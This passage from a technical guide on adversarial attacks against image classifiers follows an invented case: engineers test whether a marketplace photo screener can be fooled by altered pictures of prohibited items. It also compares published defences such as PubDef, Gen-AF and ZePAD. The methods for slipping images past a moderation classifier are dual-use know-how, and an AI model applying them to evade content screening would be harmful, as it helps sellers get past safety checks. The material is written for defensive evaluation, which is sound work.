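Some papers divide the success of a transfer attack by the success of a white-box attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use the white-box result on the same target. *StyleAT* (2026), a paper on defending face recognition, averages a similar ratio over several targets. Oliynyk and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed standard for measuring transferability, so a reader has to check the formula in each paper.

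Such a ratio also doesn't show how often either attack succeeds. If a white-box attack broke 900 of the screener's 920 photographs, the ratio for feature matching would be 410/900, or 0.46. The ratio would be the same for a much safer system on which feature matching broke 41 photographs and the white-box attack broke 90. The engineers should therefore report the ratio only alongside the two success rates.

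### Comparing attacks by running time

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of rounds. Suya and colleagues argue for comparing them after equal running time instead, because a round takes much longer in some attacks than in others.

Researchers compared targeted attacks of very different speeds on DenseNet201, an image classifier. They ran each attack first for 100 rounds and then for 30 minutes per batch of images. After 100 rounds, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM. With equal time, the order reversed, because MIDI-FGSM could complete nearly twice as many rounds. A third attack, Admix-FGSM, was close to MIDI-FGSM after equal rounds but well behind it after equal time.

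Running time depends on the hardware and on how efficiently someone wrote the code, and Suya and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to standardise. Wang, Ge and colleagues fix the number of rounds in their benchmark at 10 for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, but they recommend that papers also report how much computation an attack uses. It makes sense to record the time, the number of rounds and the graphics card.

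The scope gives the seller 48 hours on one graphics card. If he has 20 pictures to alter, he can spend 2.4 hours on each. The engineers would need 2,400 hours to spend that long on each of 1,000 photographs. They could instead spend the full 2.4 hours on each of 50 photographs, which takes 120 hours, and plot the success rate against time. If the curve flattens after ten minutes, ten minutes each is enough for the other 950.

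### Whether a numeric budget matches what people notice

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compares four attacks meant to make a classifier label cats as dogs. All four need the target's scores, so the seller couldn't use them on the screener, but they are still useful for checking what a budget means.

The researchers showed 127 people a mix of original and altered pictures and asked them to rate how altered each one looked, from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible). Every attack had the same L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. In separate tests with a budget of 0.1, they trained a detector to recognise each attack from the picture's frequency pattern and saved the altered pictures as JPEG files. The detector's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

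| Attack | People's ratings of 0 or 1 | Detector's AUC | Survived JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 82.34% | 0.73 | 1.33% |
| ECLIPSE (the researchers' own) | 62.55% | 0.50 | 18.67% |
| SimBA | 27.23% | 0.63 | 2.00% |
| Square Attack | 8.94% | 0.96 | 15.33% |

With the same numeric budget, one attack was about nine times as likely as another to get a rating of 0 or 1. The budget doesn't limit how many colour values change or what pattern they form. The Square Attack covers the picture with large coloured squares, which are easy to see even when each one is faint.

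SimBA-DCT was the hardest attack for people to see but the second easiest for the detector to catch, so an attack that passes one of these tests may fail the other.

The JPEG column counts pictures whose confidence score for the chosen label fell by less than 0.05. In their conclusion, Panebianco and colleagues say ECLIPSE succeeds after compression in 89% of cases, but that figure counts pictures whose score fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so a picture that then loses 0.2 may no longer count as a dog. The 18.67% figure is safer evidence that the attack survives compression.

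The survey respondents, probably mostly students under 30, were asked to look for alterations, so a busy moderator might miss more. Detection was also easier than it would be in practice, because the detector had already seen examples of the attack. Even so, the gaps between the attacks are too wide to treat an epsilon as a measure of what people notice.

Besides testing at 8/255 and 16/255, the engineers should show moderators a mix of altered and unaltered pictures. They should also run every picture through the marketplace's real compression before counting it as a success.

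### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| The attack code has a bug | The white-box attack leaves photographs unbroken even with a huge budget |
| The classifier's gradients mislead the attack | An attack without gradients breaks photographs that the white-box attack couldn't |
| Distortion does most of the work | Random noise breaks nearly as many photographs |
| Ordinary mistakes count as successes | The "success rate" is above zero when epsilon is zero |
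| The attack stops too early | Success rises when it continues after fooling the surrogate |
| The tester uses feedback that the attacker wouldn't have | A "one attempt" result involved several versions of each photograph |
| The tester never saved the altered pictures | Success falls after saving and reloading them |
| The tester used the wrong release of the encoder | The public copy and the deployed frozen encoder give different features for the same photograph |
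| The attacks had unequal resources | The logs show different surrogates, query limits or running times |

Engineers can easily make the sixth error by accident if they save a picture after every ten rounds and count the attack as successful when any version works. This gives the attacker many attempts. For a one-attempt test, they should choose the number of rounds using separate photographs.

Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several studies had tested altered pictures without first saving them as ordinary image files. They also advise using the latest weights for ResNet models in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, because the newer ones are more robust. That is good advice for a benchmark, but the engineers should attack with the release that the screener uses, even if it is old.

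A test can avoid all these errors and still miss a serious weakness. Carlini and colleagues give the same warning about their own checklist and ask evaluators not to follow it blindly.

### A reporting template

The entries on the right continue the invented example.

| Item | What the engineers write |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 2 of the scope statement, with the date of the test |
| System | Screener release 14, including resizing and compression. It returns the top label only |
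| Photographs | 1,000 prohibited items, one new photograph each. The screener blocked 920 unaltered |
| Cells tested | Same base model with one attempt and with up to 20 blocked uploads; unrelated model with one attempt |
| Attacks | The three attacks, with every setting, the release of each surrogate, the number of rounds, and ten minutes per photograph on a named graphics card |
| Permitted change | L-infinity, 8/255, measured after saving and reloading each file |
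| Main result | 36% still blocked (33% to 39%), with up to three uploads per item |
| One attempt | 51% still blocked (48% to 54%), under feature matching |
| Controls | Random noise broke 40 of the 920 and the white-box attack broke 900. The screener has no added defence, so there was no undefended copy to test |
| Held-back models | None yet, because the engineers haven't tuned a defence |
| Human check | How many people saw the altered pictures, and how many recognised the item |
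| Not tested | The 16/255 budget, visible patches, and a surrogate from the same model family |

The engineers should attach a file with one row for each photograph and one column for each attack, with each cell showing whether the screener blocked that photograph under that attack. An auditor with a different scope could then drop the attacks that don't apply and recalculate the result without rerunning the tests.

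## Choosing defences and testing again

In the invented test, the screener blocked only 36% of the prohibited items when the seller could upload three altered pictures of each. To raise that figure, the engineers can interfere with any step the seller has to take.

| What the seller does | Possible defences | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Works out which encoder the screener uses | Remove public clues, retrain the encoder | Fingerprinting on the new release |
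| Prepares a picture on that encoder | Move the features away from the public copy, or train the encoder on altered pictures | Feature matching and disruption, on the public encoder and on a defended copy that the tester trains |
| Prepares a picture on other public models | PubDef | Attacks from held-back models, including adversarially trained ones |
| Gets the picture past the screener | Distort the upload, or check the label with more classifiers | Attacks that allow for the extra step, and honest pictures |
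| Learns from blocked uploads | Return only the label, add noise, limit and monitor uploads | Label-only and hybrid attacks through several accounts |

A defence against one step may not affect the others, so the engineers have to rerun other attacks as well as the one they designed it to stop.

### Training against other public models

Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef for TAPM, where the attacker prepares images using public models that perform the same task as the target. They argue that a company should first use every control outside the model, such as secret weights and query limits, and then train the model against the attacks that those controls can't stop.

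Choosing a defence can be treated as a game. The attacker chooses a public model and an attack algorithm, the defender chooses which model to deploy, and the defender's payoff is the resulting accuracy. In a small version of the game, the attacker had four public models and one algorithm, PGD, and the defender had four models, each trained to resist PGD from one of the public models. If the defender always deployed the same model, the attacker could choose the attack that model handles worst, so the defender does best by choosing at random, with a suitable probability for each model. If both players choose optimally, accuracy averages 73.0%.

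The defender can do much better by training a single model against all four attacks. A model trained with equal weight on each had an accuracy of 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on the attack.

Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best strategies for this second game, so PubDef relies on an approximation. Training minimises

L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y)

where f is the classifier, y the correct label, L the loss, and xᵢ the picture x after attack i. The weights πᵢ add up to 1. The first term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary pictures, and the sum makes it accurate on altered ones.

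One variant of PubDef gives more weight to the attacks that currently cause the highest loss. For example, if the loss is 0.1 on a picture of a knife and 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 on versions altered by three different attacks, equal weights give an average attack loss of 0.6 and a total of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The variant would use weights of about 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56, which raise the total to about 0.88 and concentrate training on the third attack.

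Ordinary adversarial training has to prepare new altered pictures throughout training, because the attacks depend on the model's changing weights. PubDef's attacks come from public models that don't change, so a team can prepare them once. Let T be the time ordinary adversarial training takes for one epoch (one pass through the data). Preparing four versions of every picture on each of four public models takes about 16T, and each epoch then takes 0.2T. Fifty epochs therefore take about 26T, including preparation, instead of 50T.

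That estimate is for the variant that needs the least computation, which picks one attack at random at each step. On ImageNet, it reached 58.6% adversarial accuracy, 4.4 points below the best variant. Teams can lose less accuracy by instead reducing computation through preparing one version of each picture rather than four. This lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

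PubDef trains on one public model for each type of training, because Sitawarin and colleagues found that the type of training mattered more than architecture or other differences. They started with the most robust model they could find for each type, except ordinary training, for which they picked any model. When they instead chose at random within each type, adversarial accuracy fell by an average of 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes. Training on all 24 public models raised adversarial accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

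### How well PubDef held up

The table gives ImageNet results. Adversarial accuracy is the accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 pairs of public model and attack algorithm.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef was far more accurate than the adversarially trained model, both with and without an attack, and lost less than two points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell further, from 81.5% to 76.2%.

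The comparison slightly favours PubDef. Sitawarin and colleagues tried six ways of setting the weights, which gave between 57.3% and 63.0% on the same attacks, and the table shows the best result. (The paper's 62.3% figure is for equal weights.) The adversarially trained model is the best one with PubDef's architecture, so a different architecture might do better. Neither advantage is nearly large enough to account for the gap of almost 27 percentage points.

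PubDef's 7.6-point drop on unfamiliar ImageNet attacks came from an attack generated on a public ResNet-50, the same architecture PubDef uses. A tester should therefore hold back at least one model with the target's architecture.

PubDef may handle unfamiliar attacks well because many attacks are alike. Sitawarin and colleagues examined the changes that all the attacks made to each of three CIFAR-10 pictures. For attacks prepared on adversarially trained models, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation, although each picture has 3,072 colour values. If most attacks use the same few directions, a few examples are enough to train against them. An attack that used other directions could do much more damage.

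Sitawarin and colleagues also combined public models into three ensembles, each with one model per training type, and ran all 11 algorithms on each. PubDef's accuracy was 91.7% under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 88.6% under the strongest attack from a single model. This is surprising because attacks from ensembles usually transfer better. But they tried only 33 ensemble attacks, compared with 264 single-model attacks, and left more advanced ensemble methods for later work.

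PubDef's accuracy falls to 0% against an attacker who has its weights, because the attacker can search for any change within the budget and training covered only a small part of those changes.

PubDef's tests follow TAPM, so they don't cover an attacker who has the target's encoder or trains his own surrogate. The seller can do both. PubDef's training recipe is public, so the seller could also train his own PubDef model and attack that.

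The engineers could prepare pictures by feature matching on their own encoder and add them to the training set. They would have to retrain the encoder as well as the head, because no head can separate two pictures with identical features.

### Moving the features away from the public copy

Ordinary fine-tuning may not change the encoder enough to protect the classifier. Wang and colleagues followed PyTorch's tutorial to fully fine-tune a classifier for ants and bees, and feature-matching attacks using the public model still succeeded 87.4% of the time. They trained for only 25 epochs at a low learning rate, so the weights probably changed very little.

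Wang and colleagues therefore developed a defence that forces the features to change. They unfreeze all the layers and retrain the classifier on the same data, but require that

Σₓ ‖|W| ∘ (T(x) − S(x))‖₂ > D

T(x) is the output of the last frozen layer in the base model, and S(x) is the output of the same layer in the deployed model. |W| gives more weight to the features that the next layer uses most. The sum covers the training images, and the team raises the threshold D while clean accuracy remains acceptable.

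A large distance doesn't guarantee protection. If retraining added the same numbers to every picture's features, the distance would be large, but the features of the knife and the teapot would be exactly as far apart as before. The head could compensate by changing its constants, and feature matching would work as well as before. The engineers therefore have to judge this defence by running the attack.

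In Wang and colleagues' tests, retraining cut the success rate of targeted attacks on the face recogniser from 92.6% to 30.87%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.55% to 95.69%. On the iris recogniser, targeted success fell to 12.6% and clean accuracy rose by almost three points. Untargeted attacks still succeeded more than 91% of the time on both recognisers.

This is encouraging for the marketplace because the seller needs a targeted attack, but he can upload more than one picture. If each had an independent 30.87% chance of success, three uploads would give him a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

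Wang and colleagues also report that the defence hides the base model, because their fingerprinting method returned a Gini coefficient above 0.98 even for the right candidate. This is weak evidence because the method also fails on classifiers with ordinary retrained layers. The engineers should instead repeat Chen and colleagues' label-only method.

Wang and colleagues see no clear way around the defence, because the attacker lacks the private training data and so can't reproduce the retrained model. They didn't test an attacker who retrains a copy on similar data.

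### Checking the label with pruned classifiers

In *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) keep the original classifier and check its answers with many small classifiers, each covering only two of the classes. They make each small classifier by pruning the base model, which means removing the parts that respond least to its two classes. Pruning makes each one differ from the public copy and from the other small classifiers.

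The original classifier labels each incoming picture. The system then randomly picks five of the small classifiers that include that label, and rejects the picture if any of them disagrees. Wu and colleagues used a face recogniser to compare this defence with two from Wang and colleagues. One is the retraining described above, and the other drops random pixels from the picture before classifying it.

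| Defence | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% |
| Dropping random pixels | 49.0% | 4.8% | 90.8% |
| Moving the features | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% |
| Pruned classifiers | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% |

The table probably understates how well dropping pixels works. Wang and colleagues found a gentler setting that kept 91.4% clean accuracy and cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 30.3%. Dropping pixels is also the only defence in the table that needs no training, but they point out that an attacker can get past it by dropping random pixels while preparing the image.

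Using pruned classifiers is the only one of the three defences that stops most untargeted attacks, but only if the attacker doesn't expect it. When Wu and colleagues gave the attacker identical pruned classifiers to attack, targeted success rose from 6.1% to 26.2%, and untargeted success from 8.5% to 80.1%. When the attacker knew the method but not how heavily each layer had been pruned, targeted success was 10.1% and untargeted success was 40.0%. It isn't clear whether these results are for one small classifier or for a group of five.

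Wu and colleagues conclude that their defence remains robust when the attacker knows about it. This is defensible for targeted attacks, but the table's best result against untargeted attacks depends almost entirely on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

The screener would need 45 small classifiers, one for each pair of its ten classes. The seller succeeds only if a picture gets the label for ordinary goods, so the nine that compare ordinary goods with a prohibited class matter most. Only one of those nine is trained to tell knives from ordinary goods, and five chosen at random would include it just 56% of the time. The engineers should run all nine. But if each wrongly rejected 1% of honest sellers' pictures, independently of the others, together they would reject nearly 9%.

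### Training the encoder to resist

Two more recent defences try to make the encoder itself harder to fool. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* first tests older defences against the universal patterns of Zhou and colleagues and of Ban and Dong, which disrupt an encoder's features, and finds that most do badly.

- They distorted the pictures in 19 ways, such as blur and compression. Even at the highest severity, Zhou and colleagues' pattern succeeded more than 40% of the time.
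- They pruned the encoder. By the time they had removed 60% of its weights, accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%, and the attacks were only slightly weaker.
- They adversarially trained only the head. The attacks still succeeded more than 50% of the time on average.

Gen-AF trains the encoder and the head on altered pictures, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.005 for the head. The encoder's rate is lower so that the encoder keeps most of what it learned in pretraining. In one test, an encoder rate of 0.01 reduced clean accuracy from about 78% to 25%. An extra term in the loss keeps the altered pictures arranged in feature space much like the originals. Finally, the method finds the 20% of layers that contribute least to robustness and retrains them on ordinary pictures.

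For one encoder pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to STL10, Gen-AF raised clean accuracy from 62.81% to 68.69%, and accuracy under Zhou and colleagues' attack was 62.28%. TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, reached about 51% on both. But Gen-AF's effect on clean accuracy varied widely between encoders. With another encoder, pretrained on CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy on STL10 from 83.23% to 60.62%. The engineers can't assume that their encoder would do as well as the first.

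Gen-AF may also help against threats other than the seller's usual attack. When it was combined with input distortion, the classifier correctly identified more than 90% of traffic signs that carried an adversarial patch. Applying Gen-AF to a backdoored encoder cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.64% to 3.24% on traffic signs, but only to 30.74% on house numbers.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, February 2026) proposed ZePAD, which uses three encoders. The team adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders and trains the third on its own unaltered pictures. Each encoder has its own head, and answers from more confident encoders count for more.

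Lei and colleagues present ZePAD as an improvement on Gen-AF, which they say cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69% in one case. Those figures appear to be for encoders pretrained on different datasets. In Gen-AF's own results, clean accuracy rose for both encoders, from 81.99% to 82.14% for the first and from 62.81% to 68.69% for the second.

ZePAD's results are still good. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to STL10, it raised average clean accuracy from 63.69% to 80.63%, and accuracy under Zhou and colleagues' attack from 35.97% to 70.98%. It also gives some protection on tasks it wasn't adversarially trained for. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it reached 55.00% accuracy under attack on traffic signs, compared with 17.22% for undefended encoders.

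Much of the protection seems to come from having more encoders. In one test on ANIMALS10, an undefended encoder was 35.46% accurate under attack. Three encoders without any adversarial training reached 59.40%, and the full method reached 74.71%. The attack was prepared on one encoder, which gave the others an advantage. A well-informed attacker could remove that advantage by preparing the image on both public encoders at once.

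The voting rule worries me more. If an encoder's highest class probability is m, its vote has a weight proportional to

m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

Suppose the seller makes the knife's features match those of an accepted listing on one public encoder. That encoder then labels the knife as ordinary goods with 99% confidence, while the other two correctly label it a knife with 70% confidence. The three encoders' weights are about 4.31, 1.28 and 1.28, so the fooled encoder has 63% of the vote and the knife gets through. Feature matching is meant to produce a confident wrong answer, whereas an attack that only disrupts features may leave an encoder with low confidence. A team that adopts ZePAD should therefore test it with feature matching before relying on it.

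The four defences also differ in cost and in how much the attacker knew.

| Defence | Reported or likely cost | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the features | Two hours of training for the face recogniser, instead of several minutes | The base model, but not the defence |
| Pruned classifiers | 36 minutes of training, 3% more memory, and 2.11 seconds per picture instead of 0.54 on one processor core | Tested with and without knowledge of the defence |
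| Gen-AF | 20.9 seconds per epoch, against 60.9 for TRADES on the same encoder | The public encoder, but not how the team had retrained it |
| ZePAD | Roughly three times the computing per picture, plus training an encoder | In the main tests, how the attacked encoder was pretrained and on what data |

### What secrecy is worth

Wu and colleagues' results show how to measure the protection that secrecy gives. The engineers can have someone who knows the secret and someone who doesn't each run the attack, then compare their success rates.

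In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied the effect of hiding only whether a model has a defence. They ran nine transfer attacks on 92 undefended and 89 defended models. The table gives the average share of CIFAR-10 images that the target model mislabelled under attack.

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
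|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| Defended | 25.3% | 20.4% |

Attackers did better when the surrogate matched the target. Against defended targets, attacks built on a defended surrogate raised the error rate 8.1 points above its level without an attack, while attacks built on an undefended surrogate raised it 2.5 points. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, with smaller gaps.

Awad and colleagues also found that adversarially trained surrogates work best against adversarially trained targets. But in their experiments, these surrogates were also slightly better against ordinary targets, whereas here they were much worse. The studies used different attacks and models, so a tester should try both kinds of surrogate against any target.

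Fenaux and colleagues then calculated how much an attacker gains from knowing the target's status before choosing a surrogate. The average gain was only 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

The table helps to explain why the gain is so small. A defended target makes fewer errors than an undefended one, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. A provider that cares only about attacks will therefore defend its model. The attacker can guess this and pick a defended surrogate, so the provider gains nothing by keeping its choice secret.

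Real providers also care about clean accuracy, so some leave their models undefended. An attacker who wrongly assumes that such a model is defended would cause errors on 25.3% of pictures instead of 77.4%. The seller can avoid this mistake by uploading one picture prepared on each kind of surrogate, so hiding the screener's status might lead to only one blocked upload.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that concealing a defence can help a provider, and in principle they are right. The obvious objection is that secrets leak. If an attack succeeds with probability a while the secret holds and b after it leaks, and the chance of a leak is q, the expected success rate is

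(1 − q)a + qb

Untargeted attacks on the pruned classifiers succeed 8.5% of the time in the favourable test and 80.1% of the time after a leak. If the chance of a leak is 30%, the expected success rate is 30%, more than three times the rate in the favourable test.

After a leak, a team can at least prune its classifiers differently and deploy the new ones the same day. I would keep defence settings out of public documents, since this takes almost no effort, but share them with the auditor and base the main result on tests by someone who has them.

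### Noise, upload limits and monitoring

Defences against query-based attacks are meant to stop the attacker from learning from the target's answers. One such defence adds random noise to each picture before classifying it. A query-based attack compares the target's answers to slightly different pictures, and the noise makes small differences between those answers harder to detect.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested added noise on CIFAR-10 against the Square Attack, which sees the target's scores.

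| Model | Noise | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Undefended | Strong | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained | None | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarially trained | Strong | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | None | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | Strong | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Adding noise helps PubDef a great deal but lowers its clean accuracy by seven points. Its lead over the adversarially trained model shrinks from 10.8 points to 3.9 on clean inputs, and is less than a point after 1,000 attack queries. PubDef is much more attractive for a system that can limit queries without noise.

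Label-only attacks are more relevant to the screener. Sitawarin and colleagues ran one with 1,000 queries and no added noise, and measured the average L-infinity change it needed. On CIFAR-10, this was about 7/255 for the undefended model, 12/255 for PubDef and 39/255 for the adversarially trained model. On ImageNet, it was between 46/255 and 51/255 for all three. The seller would reach the limit of 20 blocked uploads long before he could finish such an attack.

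Monitoring systems look for signs of a query-based attack, such as many near-copies of one picture. An attack prepared on the seller's own computer leaves few such signs because it may need only one upload. A strict rule would also block an honest seller who uploads photographs of ten similar lamps.

The engineers can test the monitoring by repeating the trial in which a colleague uploads versions of a blocked picture. This time, the colleague prepares the versions on the public encoder first and waits a day between uploads. If he can continue after 20 blocked uploads, the limit in the scope is too low.

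### Testing the defended screener

Suppose the engineers choose a method like Gen-AF because their encoder is public and the seller can match its features. They include pictures made by feature matching in the training data, keep the upload limit and still return only the label.

The tester shouldn't just run the old altered pictures through the new screener. Those pictures were made for an encoder that the marketplace no longer uses, so many will fail even if the new encoder is just as easy to attack. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that testers should attack any defence using knowledge of how it works. The tester should follow the published method to retrain a copy of the public encoder on the data that the scope allows, then use that copy to prepare new pictures.

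A seller could do this in the time available. In the Gen-AF tests, 50 epochs at 20.9 seconds each would take about 17 minutes. The encoder in those tests was small, but even a far slower run would fit within the 48 hours set in the scope.

The results might look like this. All the figures are invented, and those under attack allow up to three uploads per item.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
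| Prohibited items blocked, unaltered | 92% | 91% |
| Ordinary goods accepted | 97% | 95% |
| Blocked, using the old altered pictures | 36% | 81% |
| Blocked, using new pictures prepared on the public encoder | 36% | 70% |
| Blocked, using new pictures prepared on the tester's retrained copy | n/a | 52% |
| Blocked, when the tester has all the weights | 2% | 9% |

The engineers should report that the defence raised the share blocked from 36% to 52%, rather than report the 81%, which would be the easiest figure to obtain and the most misleading.

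The marketplace may decide whether to deploy the defence based on the row for ordinary goods. If it receives 100,000 pictures a day and 95% show ordinary goods, a drop in accuracy on those pictures from 97% to 95% means 1,900 more honest listings blocked every day. The 1,000 photographs in the earlier test all showed prohibited items, so that test couldn't measure this increase.

The engineers should also repeat the fingerprinting and the transfer attacks from unrelated models, since retraining may have made the screener more vulnerable to both. They need to rerun every test whenever they change the encoder or the defence. If the marketplace later puts the defended screener in its phone app, a seller can extract the weights, and the main result becomes 9%.
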